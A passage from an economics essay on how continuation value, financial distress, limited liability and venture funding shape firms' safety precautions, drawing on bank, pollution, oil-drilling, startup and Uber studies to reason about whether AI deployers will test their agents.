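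People may also value survival for its own sake. Ryan Oprea's *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants withdrew earnings from a cash reserve that rose and fell at random. Withdrawing too much exposed them to bankruptcy, but the policy that earned the most on average did not always give the best odds of survival. When the two goals conflicted sharply, participants kept too much cash in reserve and earned less than they could have. This shows that people may give up earnings to keep a business going. No one outside the business could be harmed in the experiment, so it does not show whether people would also take more care to avoid harming others in order to keep the business going.

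### Accidents that damage a firm's other products

A firm that can easily pay for an accident may have a similar reason for caution. Suppose the first firm, which has the $50m to pay its victims, also sells accounting software. If a network accident would drive away customers worth another $150m in profits, the firm has $200m at stake and launches only agents worth more than $2.9m. A new company with one product has no other sales to lose. The larger firm could therefore be more cautious than the new company, even though only the larger firm can absorb the loss.

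Whether this caution is excessive again depends on where the $150m goes. If customers switch to equally good accounting software, the firm loses a great deal but society loses very little. If the accident showed that the firm was careless in general, their departure would be useful, and the fear of it would give the firm good reason to be careful in all its work.

An accident can also damage the reputation of other companies' products, which has the opposite effect. Trout discusses a possible "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, that would harm the whole industry's reputation. The company that caused it would bear only part of that damage. A deployer therefore tends to overcount the sales its rivals would gain from its accident and ignore the sales they would lose.

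### Evidence from banks

Banks offer the best-known evidence that firms take fewer risks when they have more to lose. A bank needs a charter, or licence, and loses it if the bank fails. For decades, American rules on where banks could open branches and what they could sell limited competition and made charters valuable. But banks were also strongly tempted to take risks, because the government insured deposits and charged every bank the same rate, and insured depositors had no reason to demand more interest from a risky bank.

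In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), the economist Michael Keeley asked why deposit insurance had worked well for half a century and then run into trouble in the 1980s. He argued that growing competition had reduced the value of bank charters, so banks had less reason to resist the temptation to take risks. He tested this on large American bank holding companies, using the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their book value to measure the value of its charter. Banks with higher ratios held more capital relative to their assets and paid lower interest on large certificates of deposit. Deposit insurance covered only the first $100,000, so buyers of these certificates could lose money if the bank failed, and they demanded more interest from banks they thought were riskier.

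Later work mostly supported him. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, in *Banks with Something to Lose* (1996), studied bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994 and found that those with more valuable franchises held more capital and had less risky portfolios, mainly because they spread their lending more widely. But in both studies, good managers might have made a bank both valuable and safe, in which case the value of the franchise would not be the cause of the safety. Jie Gan addressed this in *Banking Market Structure and Financial Stability* (2004) by studying savings institutions caught in the Texas property crash of the 1980s. The crash reduced their franchise value for reasons largely outside their control, and they responded by taking more risk.

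Before the 2008 financial crisis, some very profitable banks bought large amounts of untested securities, even though they had much to lose by failing. *Bank Profitability, Leverage Constraints, and Risk-Taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2020) offers an explanation. In its model, a profitable core business makes a bank warier of any given gamble but also lets it borrow more, so it can gamble on a larger scale. The second effect can outweigh the first. A software company with a very profitable main product could likewise be careful with each AI agent and still deploy so many that its total risk grew.

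The evidence from banks supports the claim that owners take more care when they have future profits to lose, but it applies only partly to AI. Keeley studied banks' financial risks, which fell mostly on lenders and the deposit insurer. None of the studies measured precautions that protect strangers from accidents. Bank charters were also valuable because regulators kept competitors out, while an AI deployer's future profits depend on staying ahead of rivals who can enter freely. If competition erodes those profits, Keeley's argument implies that deployers will become less careful even if their assets and the law stay the same.

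### Google and OpenAI in 2022

The release of ChatGPT seems to fit the theory. OpenAI, then a much smaller company than Google, released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. Google had built a comparable system, LaMDA, but had not released it as a general chatbot. CNBC reported in December that employees had asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that Google faced much greater "reputational risk" than a startup and had to move more cautiously. He said that such models can make things up and that accuracy matters greatly in anything resembling search. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said that Google needed to be "bold and responsible" in this area.

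Google was in a similar position to the firm with the accounting software. It could have paid for almost any harm a chatbot was likely to cause, but an embarrassing failure might have reduced trust in the search engine that earned most of its revenue. OpenAI had no comparable business to damage.

Google soon became less cautious. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March. Promotional material for the announcement included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope. After journalists noticed, the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100bn in a day. The fall suggests that the executives' worry had some basis, although investors may have been reacting as much to competition from Microsoft, which had presented a chatbot for its rival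 search engine that same week, as to the error.

The episode cannot show that Google held back because it had more to lose. Chatbots cost more to run than ordinary searches and might have reduced clicks on advertisements, so Google had commercial reasons to wait that its executives had little incentive to emphasise. OpenAI lowered expectations by presenting ChatGPT as a research preview, and it wanted users' feedback to improve its models. It also had something to lose, since investors already valued it in the billions. The two companies differed in their products, management and purposes as well as in their size.

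Google's reversal is more informative than its initial caution, because its wealth and legal exposure hardly changed in those ten weeks. But once ChatGPT looked like a threat to search, holding back a chatbot no longer protected Google's future profits as clearly as before. Similarly, in Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm with a great deal to lose becomes less careful when the main danger to it shifts from an accident to losing its market.

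## Risk-taking by firms close to failure

The prospect of future profits makes a firm's owners careful only while they expect the firm to survive. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained how the owners of a firm with large debts can profit from a bet that loses money on average. The owners keep the gains, while creditors or victims bear much of the loss. Economists call it risk-shifting when owners take more risk for this reason.

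Suppose a firm has $10m and owes a bank $9m. It can keep its money safe, or put it all into a project that is equally likely to leave it with $14m or $2m.

| | Owners get | Bank gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play safe | $1m | $9m | $10m |
| Bet succeeds | $5m | $9m | $14m |
| Bet fails | $0 | $2m | $2m |
| Average result of the bet | $2.5m | $5.5m | $8m |

The bet loses $2m on average, but the owners gain $1.5m because the bank loses $3.5m. They would turn it down if they had more than $3m of continuation value, since a 50% chance of losing that would outweigh their $1.5m gain.

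Accident victims are in much the same position as the bank, except that the bank chose to lend. Unlike strangers harmed by an AI agent, a bank can charge the firm more interest or write conditions (covenants) into the loan, such as a minimum amount of cash that the firm must hold.

Even risk-averse owners can behave this way. In the model from *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, a risk-averse firm with limited liability always takes more risk than it would if it had to cover all its losses. If its value falls below a certain threshold, it "bets for resurrection" by investing as much as it can in the risky project.

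Owners often leave such decisions to managers, who have different things to lose. *Risk Taking and Ruin* (Rose-Ackerman, 1991) considered managers' stakes in their firms, including pay in shares and concern for their reputations. These stakes can encourage or discourage risk-taking as ruin approaches. Shares give managers the same reason to gamble as the owners have. Managers who want to protect their jobs and reputations have reason to play safe, unless only a win would keep the firm open.

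Managers have good reason to worry about their jobs when their firm is in financial distress. Rasmussen, in *The Ex Ante Effects of Bankruptcy Reform on Investment Incentives*, cites a study in which only 29% of senior managers kept theirs. The law professors Jennifer Arlen and William Carney found that managers become more likely to commit securities fraud as their firms near bankruptcy, despite the risk of prison. This suggests that some people will take large personal risks to save a failing company.

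### Gambling and running out of cash

A firm can also cut spending on safety without wanting to gamble, because of a problem economists call debt overhang. Suppose the firm with the $9m debt now has only $6m, all of it in equipment, and $0.9m of tests would add $1.35m to its value. The tests are a good investment, but the firm would still be worth less than it owes, so the bank would receive the entire gain. The owners therefore have no reason to pay for the tests. A new lender would also refuse to fund them unless the bank let it be repaid first.

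A firm that was only short of cash would run the tests if someone lent it the money on suitable terms, while a firm that was gambling would spend the loan on something else. In practice, cash shortages and gambling overlap. Ohlrogge points out that owners who were personally liable for the harm would have a stronger reason to find the money for safety.

A startup can face a similar problem even if it has no debt. Take the firm with $5m in assets, and suppose its business will be worth another $40m to the owners if it survives. It is spending its cash quickly. Testing its network agent would delay the launch by several months, during which a rival could sign up the customers the firm needs. The firm has a 50% chance of surviving if it launches now and a 30% chance if it tests first.

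The delay costs the owners $8m (20% of $40m). By reducing accidents, the tests would save them at most $1.35m, which is what a firm certain to have the full $45m to lose would save. The owners would save less than that, because a startup that is going to fail anyway loses much less in an accident. They therefore launch without testing, and would do so even if the tests themselves were free.

The owners skip the tests mainly because they want the firm to survive, as in Evans and Gilpatric's model when poor profits are the main threat. Limited liability matters less, because even if the owners had to pay the full $50m of damages themselves, the tests would save them at most $2.7m (3% of the $50m and the $40m business together).

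Whether skipping the tests is also bad for society depends on how much value would be lost if the startup closed. The tests prevent $1.5m of expected harm and cost $0.9m, so they are worth $0.6m before counting the delay, which makes closure 20 percentage points more likely. Skipping them is therefore bad for society if closure would destroy less than about $3m of value, perhaps because a rival with an equally good agent would serve the same customers. If closure would destroy more, and the agent is worth launching at all, launching it untested is efficient, and a rule that made the startup wait would do more harm than good.

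The answer changes if the accident could do much more harm, say $500m. The tests would then prevent $15m of expected harm, more than the tests and the delay would cost even if the whole $40m were lost with the startup. But they would still save the owners at most $1.35m. Launching without the tests is most worrying when a startup's failures could cause far more damage than the startup will ever be worth.

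### Water pollution before bankruptcy

Few researchers have measured how firms near failure treat strangers. Ohlrogge did so for 351 US companies that went bankrupt between 1992 and early 2020. They owned 583 facilities with Clean Water Act permits, which limit how much of each pollutant a facility may release into public waterways. Facilities measure their own releases and generally report them at least once a quarter. Ohlrogge matched each of the 583 with five facilities in the same industry that filed a similar number of reports and whose owners did not go bankrupt.

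Four years before bankruptcy, the average facility exceeded a limit 0.5 to 0.6 times a quarter. The rate rose to nearly 0.8 in the last year or two before bankruptcy and fell to about 0.5 after the company filed. Compared with the matched facilities, violations were 50% higher in the two years before bankruptcy than they had been more than four years before it. Serious violations, in which a facility released at least twice the permitted amount, rose by roughly 75–80%.

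After firms filed for bankruptcy, violations fell by 28% from their level in the final year before filing, most of the way back to where they started. Bankruptcy law eases both problems described above by temporarily stopping creditors from collecting old debts and making it easier for the firm to borrow. When the oil and gas company Vanguard Natural Resources asked a court to approve a new loan in 2017, it listed safety and environmental requirements among the costs it had to meet. Creditors also often become the new owners, and they have more to lose than the old owners did.

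Violations climbed steadily over several years, and they fell by 36% after the bankruptcy filing at the 59 companies that kept the same chief executive. Bad management does not explain either change, although it could cause both pollution and bankruptcy without financial trouble causing the pollution. The rise was just as large when Ohlrogge left out companies with prosecutions or substantial penalties and adjusted for inspections, which suggests that it did not come from fines pushing polluters into bankruptcy.

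He also found that the flow of water through the facilities, which tracks output, fell by only about 4%, so lower production probably doesn't explain much of the recovery. A judge's supervision probably doesn't fully explain it either, because violations remained about 25% lower after the firms left bankruptcy. Facilities report their own violations and may have hidden some. They would have had the strongest reason to do so just before bankruptcy, so the true rise in violations before bankruptcy was probably at least as large as the reported one.

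The study is less clear about whether these firms committed violations because they were gambling or because they were short of cash. Violations rose most at firms with the fewest assets relative to their debts and those with the least cash. But many firms had both problems, and when Ohlrogge included both measures in one analysis, neither was statistically significant. The recovery after filing was significantly larger among firms that had been short of cash, while the corresponding result for insolvency was too imprecise to be informative. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from this difference.

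Violations rose most at the firms with the least future to protect. They rose by 41% at companies that filed to reorganise, by 114% at those that filed for liquidation, and by 213% at liquidating companies' facilities that stopped operating within three years. This fits the idea that continuation value makes owners careful, although even a healthy company might stop repairing a plant that it planned to close.

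Ohlrogge estimates that financial distress accounts for only about 5.7% of all violations of these permits, because most firms are healthy at any given time. Distress could matter much more in an industry made up mostly of young firms that have not yet made a profit.

### Lenders and the risks they watch

Studies of investment often find that firms near failure become more cautious. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, examined 184 oil and gas firms, which must tell investors how much they spend on exploratory and development wells. Exploratory wells were unsuccessful 26.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for development wells. If owners of indebted firms like to gamble, we would expect them to move money into exploration as their debts grow.

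The firms instead took less risk when they were closer to failure. In the quarter of observations with the most debt relative to assets, the share of spending that went to exploration was 21.6% lower. That share also fell in the years before firms declared bankruptcy. This pattern might arise because badly run firms both borrow too much and explore too little, so Gilje also used the falls in energy prices in 1998 and 2008, which pushed some firms much closer to distress than others. The harder-hit firms cut back on exploration relative to the rest.

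The cuts were largest at firms that had borrowed from banks, had to repay soon or had strict covenants. The banks' covenants set financial conditions and none mentioned exploration, but a firm that might breach them had good reason to avoid dry wells.

Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, reached the opposite conclusion using 40 years of data. Firms usually postpone investments when the future is very uncertain, because they can learn more by waiting. But distressed firms invested more at such times, as one would expect if their owners stood to gain from a wider range of outcomes. Their investments also produced less value when uncertainty was high, so creditors were probably bearing the losses from poor investments. The finance researchers Chen and Duchin describe the overall evidence as mixed.

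Part of the disagreement may come from how close the firms were to failure. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) studied US industrial firms hit by hurricanes, which can damage even a well-run firm's finances. Aretz and colleagues found that moderately distressed firms moved into riskier, less valuable lines of business by closing safer, more valuable operations, and then failed unusually often. Highly distressed firms did not take more risk, because they had broken their covenants and their creditors had gained control. A firm may therefore have the most freedom to gamble when it is in trouble but its lenders have not yet stepped in.

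None of these three studies measured harm to strangers. A dry well costs the firm's lenders money, so they have reason to discourage exploration, while pollution mostly costs other people money. Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, found that pollution in the industry Gilje studied got worse as firms approached failure.

The data cover 78,044 wells that 78 listed companies drilled in the United States between 2012 and 2022. A well counted as polluting if its operator used toxic chemicals to fracture the rock or burned off unwanted gas, which satellites can detect from the heat of the flame. Burning the gas is often cheaper than installing equipment to collect it, but it can lead to lawsuits and regulatory charges later. Wells were more likely to pollute when their owners had more debt or scored worse on a standard measure of bankruptcy risk. A year after a company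 filed for bankruptcy to reorganise, its wells were about 30% less likely to pollute than in the year before filing. After three years, they were still about 15% less likely.

The link between distress and pollution appeared only in states where businesses thought they faced a high risk of liability. Bellon and Boualam take this as evidence of deliberate risk-taking, because polluting is a gamble only if the firm might have to pay for it later. If firms were only short of cash, they should cut corners in every state. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because healthy firms in states with little risk of liability may already choose the cheapest method, leaving distressed firms with nothing more to cut.

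Lenders could have discouraged this pollution, as they discouraged exploration, but they had less reason to. US law largely shields banks from their borrowers' environmental liabilities. Ohlrogge adds that lenders with collateral are repaid before many pollution penalties, so a penalty may cost them little even if it bankrupts the borrower. In earlier work, he found that lenders monitored borrowers' environmental performance more strictly after a court ruling gave environmental claims higher priority in bankruptcy. The borrowers then adopted safer practices. This supports the view that lenders will try to prevent harm to strangers if they have to pay for it.

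Insurers may have played a similar role in the nuclear industry. Jonathan Feinstein found in 1989 that US nuclear plants did not commit more safety violations as their credit ratings worsened. But Ohlrogge notes that the law required these plants to carry a lot of insurance, at a price that depended on each plant's risk. An owner close to bankruptcy still had to pay more for running a dangerous plant. Feinstein's result is therefore weak evidence that uninsured firms stay careful near bankruptcy.

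Research on airlines is harder to interpret. In 1986, Devra Golbe found no relationship between airlines' profits and their safety violations, but in 1990 Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines had worse safety records. Passengers are customers, so an airline with a poor safety record can lose bookings as well as lawsuits. Profit is also a poor measure of how close a company is to failure, since an airline can lose money for years while holding large reserves, or make a profit and still be unable to repay its debts. InvestMacro's *Industrial facilities owned by profitable companies release more of their toxic waste* (2025) describes the reverse pattern in manufacturing and mining, among companies with relatively few patents and employees.

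### AI startups with no lenders

AI startups usually raise most of their money by selling shares, so they have few lenders to exploit. Rasmussen observes that a company funded entirely by shareholders may never become insolvent, however badly it is run. But it can run out of cash, and its founders and investors closely track how many months its cash will last.

Such a startup can still take risks whose losses would fall on strangers. Suppose the $5m firm has no debts, spends $1m a month and has no realistic hope of a valuable future. If it launched the agent today, the tests would save its owners $0.15m in expected losses. If it launched in four months, when it had only $1m left, the tests would save them $0.03m and use up nearly all the remaining cash. The harm a faulty update could do to other businesses would be the same on either date.

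Gilje's reassuring result therefore has little bearing on these firms. Most have no bank enforcing covenants, and the banks in Gilje's study were guarding against dry wells, which hurt the banks themselves. A startup's investors may have board seats and more influence than a bank would, but limited liability gives them little reason to insist on tests that mainly benefit strangers.

Ohlrogge's findings are more relevant, although the size of the effect could differ considerably for AI. Pollution permits set numerical limits, facilities measure their releases against them, and regulators inspect the average facility in his sample about once every two and a half years. Most AI deployers have no comparable limit on how often their systems may fail. A deployer running out of money could cut its testing without breaking a clear rule, and outsiders might not notice until something went wrong. On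 the other hand, an AI failure can harm the clients a struggling startup badly needs to keep, whereas a factory can pollute a river without harming its customers.

Financial distress may also affect the amount of risky activity differently in AI deployment than in drilling. Bellon and Boualam found that distressed firms started 11–39% fewer drilling projects, which offset at least part of the extra pollution from each well. Drilling is expensive, so a firm short of money has to do less of it. Adding another client to an AI agent costs very little by comparison, and a startup that needs to impress investors before its cash runs out has a strong incentive to sign up as many clients as it can. It could test less while deploying more.

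Bankruptcy is also less likely to restore good behaviour at an AI startup than at the companies Ohlrogge studied, many of which owned factories worth reorganising or selling to a more careful operator. A failed startup whose main assets are its staff and its code is more likely to close, like the facilities where violations rose by 213%. Closing would end the risk only if the agent stopped running. If clients kept using it after the people who maintained it had left, nobody would fix the next faulty update.

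## Startups as experiments, and who bears the cost when they fail

Many startups fail without harming anyone except the people who put money into them. Some economists see these failures as part of the cost of discovering which ideas work. They worry less about founders who take big risks than about people who never start a company because they cannot afford to fail.

### A few very large successes

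Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, argue that nobody can know in advance whether a new product or business model will work, so investors have to pay to find out. In 1999 two venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, each put $12.5m into Google after other investors had turned it down. One of them, Sequoia, had made 320 times its money by the time it sold its stake in 2005.

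Kerr and colleagues examined US startups that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss to their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but they produced about half of the total gross return. These figures rely on estimates of what many of the companies were worth at the end, though other plausible estimates gave similar results. Partners at one successful venture firm could barely predict which startups would do well. The scores they gave startups when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns.

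Investors who cannot predict which startups will succeed can still save money by stopping early. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives the example of a startup that needs $11m and has a 1% chance of being worth $1bn. Its expected value is $10m, so investing the full $11m at the start would lose $1m on average. Suppose a trial has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, the chance of reaching $1bn rises to 10%, and if it fails, the project is worthless. After a successful trial, the investor would pay $11m for something worth $100m on average, a gain of $89m. After a failed one, the investor would stop. The investor could therefore spend up to $8.9m (10% of $89m) on the trial without losing money on average, even though the project was not worth funding all at once.

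A high failure rate can be a sign that investors are trying bold ideas and dropping the bad ones. Kerr and colleagues compared startups that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with similar startups that did not. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed group had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the venture-backed survivors employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the other survivors employed two-thirds as many as their own group had. Venture capitalists choose companies they expect to grow, so their money may not have caused all of the difference.

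### Cheaper experiments and less supervision

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, studied what happens when testing a business idea becomes cheaper. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power in small amounts, so a new internet company no longer had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. This helped software companies and online retailers much more than makers of drugs or semiconductors. Ewens and colleagues compared the two groups before and after 2006, using data on 8,961 startups that raised their first venture funding between 2002 and 2010.

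First investments in the industries that benefited became 15–27% smaller relative to those in other industries. Companies that lasted three years or more still raised as much in total as before, so it had become cheaper to try an idea but not to build a large business. Investors responded by funding more startups. The number receiving their first funding each year rose from about 375 to more than 700 in the industries that benefited, and from about 350 to 450 elsewhere.

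The new founders were younger and less experienced, and their companies failed more often. But when a company raised a second round, the increase in its valuation was 15–20% larger than before, relative to the other industries. We would expect this if investors were backing more long shots, and not just worse companies.

Investors also supervised each company less, an approach people in the industry call "spray and pray". They became 14–21% less likely to take a board seat at the first round. Ewens and colleagues point out that inexperienced founders were getting less guidance when they probably needed more.

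AI deployers can now rent models as well as servers, which may have similar effects. Two founders could sell an untested network agent to their first clients before any investor asks about testing. An investor on the board might at least have noticed that they hadn't tested it.

### Making failure less painful

An investor with shares in 20 companies can accept that most of them will fail, but a founder or manager usually has only one. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how to reward someone for trying a new method that will probably not work.

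Suppose a manager has two attempts at a task, and the usual method works half the time. A new method has only a 40% chance of working at first, but if it works once, it has an 80% chance of working again. A manager who tries the new method, and returns to the old one if it fails, can expect 1.02 successes, compared with 1.00 from using the old method twice, so the new method is worth trying. But if the firm dismisses anyone whose first attempt fails, the manager can expect only 0.72 successes from the new method and 0.75 from the old one. A manager whose pay depends on success will then stick with the old method.

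Manso concludes that the best contract for encouraging new methods tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for long-term success. Dismissal is still useful for discouraging people from doing no work at all. He suggests that a lenient bankruptcy law works like such a contract because it lets failed entrepreneurs keep some of their wealth. He also argues that people may experiment too little because others can copy a pioneer's discoveries, leaving the pioneer with only part of their value.

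Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note, however, that investors can afford to back a bold project because they can stop funding it. Investors who tolerate failure by promising founders a second chance give up some of that freedom, so they may choose safer projects in the first place.

Lenient bankruptcy laws create a similar conflict between borrowers and banks, but an example shows why both might still accept them. A woman with $400,000, most of it in her house, could borrow money to start a business. She would be equally likely to gain $400,000 or lose $300,000, for an average gain of $50,000. If she has the same logarithmic utility as the founder with $1m in savings, an even chance of ending up with $800,000 or $100,000 is only as good to her as having $283,000 for certain. That is less than the $400,000 she already has, so she keeps her job.

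Now suppose that bankruptcy law lets her keep $250,000 if the business fails. The bank would lose $150,000 half the time, so to break even it charges her an extra $150,000 if she succeeds. She ends up with either $650,000 or $250,000. She values that gamble as much as $403,000 for certain, so she starts the business.

### Evidence from bankruptcy and unemployment insurance

Several studies have found that people start more businesses when failure costs them less. In *Personal Bankruptcy and the Level of Entrepreneurial Activity* (2003), Wei Fan and Michelle White compared US states, which set different limits on how much home value people can keep in bankruptcy. These limits matter to owners of unincorporated businesses because they are personally liable for the business's debts. Households were 35% more likely to own a business in states with no limit than in states with low limits.

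A French reform provides a closer test of whether the extra businesses are any good. From 2002, unemployed people could start a business without losing their unemployment insurance. Johan Hombert and colleagues, in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?* (2020), found that the reform significantly increased the number of new firms. These firms started smaller, but they survived and grew about as well as firms founded before the reform. If the insurance had mainly attracted people with poor ideas, their firms should have done worse. But the new firms took jobs from existing firms almost one for one, so the economic gain came from their higher productivity, not from extra employment.

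*Bankruptcy Codes and Innovation* (2009), by Viral Acharya and Krishnamurthy Subramanian, compared larger companies across countries. Industries that depend on new technology produced disproportionately more patents where bankruptcy law favoured debtors over creditors, and changes in the law within countries had similar effects. Kerr and colleagues cite a Japanese reform that made it less costly to close a firm and led to more entrepreneurship and risk-taking.

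Generous exemptions can make people more willing to take risks but leave them without the money to do so, because they give lenders reason to lend less. Berkowitz and White found that lenders in states with unlimited exemptions refused small firms credit more often, made them smaller loans and charged them higher interest. A later paper, *It's not (only) personal, it's business*, used 70 increases in state exemptions between 2006 and 2018 and also found that protecting debtors reduced credit to small businesses. Geraldo Cerqueiro and colleagues, in *Debtor Rights, Credit Supply, and Innovation* (2017), found that stronger protection reduced the number of patents that small firms produced.

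The French study is probably the best evidence that people who cannot absorb losses take too little risk. Before the reform, some unemployed people with ideas as good as other founders' evidently held back from starting businesses because they feared losing their benefits. But a founder who sets up a limited company already has some of the protection that the American exemptions provide, so the personal bankruptcy results apply more to a self-employed consultant deciding whether to offer AI services than to a startup that has sold shares to investors.

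The losses in these studies also fell mainly on an insurance scheme and on lenders, who could charge for the risk, rather than on strangers.

### When outsiders pay for the failures

Suppose a venture fund pays for 20 experiments that cost $1m each. One returns $40m and the rest return nothing. The fund gains $20m, and all the losses are contained, meaning that they fall on investors who chose to take the risk. If each of the 19 failures also costs outsiders $2m that they cannot recover, the fund still gains $20m, but outsiders lose $38m, for a combined loss of $18m.

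| | Investors | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 failures | −$19m | −$38m | −$57m |
| 1 success | +$39m | $0 | +$39m |
| All 20 | +$20m | −$38m | −$18m |
| Average | +$1m | −$1.9m | −$0.9m |

The fund's own results don't change, so it has no financial reason to stop. The programme as a whole becomes harmful once each failure costs outsiders more than about $1.05m ($20m divided by 19).

Owning shares in many companies protects the investors from bad luck but does nothing for the outsiders, who can even be worse off than if one company ran all 20 experiments. That company would have to pay the $38m of damages out of its $40m, and would lose $18m overall after paying for the experiments. If it expected to be liable, it would not begin. The fund can begin because the 19 failed companies have nothing left, and limited liability stops their victims from claiming the $40m.

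Adding precautions might be better than cancelling the programme. If spending an extra $0.3m on each experiment would prevent all the harm, the precautions would cost $6m in total and the programme would still gain $14m, with nobody worse off. The fund would prefer to skip them, because they would reduce its own gain from $20m to $14m.

These figures leave out benefits to outsiders, which are the main reason to think experiments are valuable to society. Customers often gain more from a successful product than they pay for it, and other companies copy it. If the one success were worth more than $18m to outsiders, the 20 experiments would be worthwhile despite the harm. The harm would still be inefficient, because the $0.3m precautions would save far more than they cost.

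The example also leaves out the damage that successful products can do. Products usually harm people only if someone buys them, and a popular one can harm a great many. An AI agent that fails because only three clients wanted it is unlikely to shut down many networks. One with 3,000 clients could shut down far more, though its maker probably has more money to pay for an accident. The greatest danger may come from companies that use investors' money to grow quickly before their product works. One example is Theranos, a blood-testing company that gave customers nearly a million test results it later had to void or correct, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Taming Unicorns* (2021).

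The ability to stop an experiment also protects investors better than it protects outsiders. An investor can refuse to pay the next $11m after a bad trial, but if the trial ran the agent on real networks, the damage may already be done. In 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona during a test. The founders could often learn the same things by running the agent on copies of their clients' networks, where a faulty update would waste only time and computing power.

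### Investors who want founders to take more risk

Founders with most of their wealth in one company may be too cautious for their investors. In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue that venture capitalists use their influence to overcome this caution. A fund's results usually depend on one or two companies that grow at least tenfold, so venture capitalists want every company to aim for that kind of growth. In return, they can let founders sell some shares early, let them keep their jobs when the company struggles, or give them a soft landing if it fails.

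The founder with $1m in savings and a company worth $45m to her would launch a tested agent only if it was worth at least $2.7m. If investors bought $10m of her shares, she would have $11m that was safe from an accident, and her minimum would fall to about $1.8m. That is roughly the efficient minimum if the firm's failure would destroy the business, but it is still too high if rivals would take the business over. Investors who make founders bolder may therefore be correcting excessive caution.

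But nothing in the bargain makes them stop at the efficient level of risk. Broughman and Wansley conclude that people outside the bargain bear risk without compensation. They offer the bargain as an explanation for some unusual features of recent venture investing, including startups that defy regulators or lose billions of dollars while they grow. Weak supervision could also explain some of this behaviour, because investors who have promised to leave founders in charge may not find out what the founders are doing.

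Wansley (2022), in *Taming Unicorns*, proposes two changes intended to deter misconduct at unicorns, which are private companies worth more than $1bn. Their number grew from 39 in 2013 to more than 600 by 2021. Their shares rarely change hands, so few outsiders have a reason to investigate them. Wansley would make the shares easier to trade and require companies with tradable shares to publish limited information. Jones, in *Untamed Unicorns*, similarly blames changes in securities law for scandals at companies such as Theranos and Uber.

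In reply, *Unicorniphobia* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) argues that pushing these companies towards the stock market could make matters worse, because managers of public companies may take excessive risks to please shareholders who care about short-term results. Traders also have good reason to uncover misconduct that will cost shareholders money, but much less reason to look for harm the company will never have to pay for.

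### Uber's entry into cities

Some startups impose risks on outsiders by ignoring rules meant to protect them. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title term for businesses that depend on changing the law. Such companies often operate in legal grey areas, try to grow "too big to ban" and ask their users for political support.

Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010, and the city's transport agency and the state regulator soon ordered it to stop. It changed its name from UberCab to Uber and carried on. It later let people without taxi licences carry passengers in their own cars, and its app directed users to petitions when officials objected. In 2013 California created a new legal category for such services. When Austin voters upheld a requirement for fingerprint checks on drivers in 2016, Uber and its rival Lyft left the city. They returned a year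 later, after the Texas legislature took over regulation from cities. Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, followed these disputes through cities, state legislatures and courts, and found that they did not fit existing models of how regulation works.

Peter Cohen and colleagues, one of whom worked for Uber, estimated in 2016 that the company's cheapest service had been worth $6.8bn more to American passengers in the previous year than they paid for it. Many cities had limited the number of taxis, which kept fares high and made taxi licences valuable. Licence owners lost heavily when Uber arrived, but much of what they lost went to passengers as cheaper and more convenient rides, so that part was not a loss to society as a whole in the way that an injury is.

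The effect on road deaths is less clear. John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi found in *The Cost of Convenience* that fatal accidents rose by about 3% after ride-hailing services reached US cities, and that the victims included pedestrians. Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis found in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities* (2021) that the services instead reduced traffic deaths by 4%, partly because fewer people drove drunk. Their estimate may be more reliable, because they had Uber's own data on the number of rides in each place. But nobody had either estimate when Uber launched, so pedestrians were part of an experiment that could have raised or lowered road deaths.

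Defenders of such companies reply that some rules deserve to be broken. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that these companies create overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. Voters who had never used a ride-hailing app could hardly have known whether they wanted their city to allow it. Pollman and Barry accept that this can be useful, but warn that companies will generally use their political power for their own benefit, and that the harm to society may sometimes be large.

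Uber had raised hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2013, so it is weak evidence about firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. But it could still leave victims uncompensated by denying responsibility. On New Year's Eve that year, an Uber driver waiting for his next passenger hit and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu in San Francisco. Uber said he had not been providing its service at the time, and its insurance did not cover drivers between rides. The company extended its cover a few months later, and California then passed a law requiring insurance whenever a driver had the app switched on. Passengers kept the new service, so the gap in cover had never been necessary to the experiment.

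## Which AI deployers can and cannot absorb a large loss

Uber could pay for the accidents its drivers caused, but many companies could not pay for the accidents their AI causes. How many companies could pay depends on the size of the accident. The $5m firm could compensate a client whose network went down for an afternoon. No company could have paid for the Covid-19 pandemic, which economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 would cost the United States alone $16tn.

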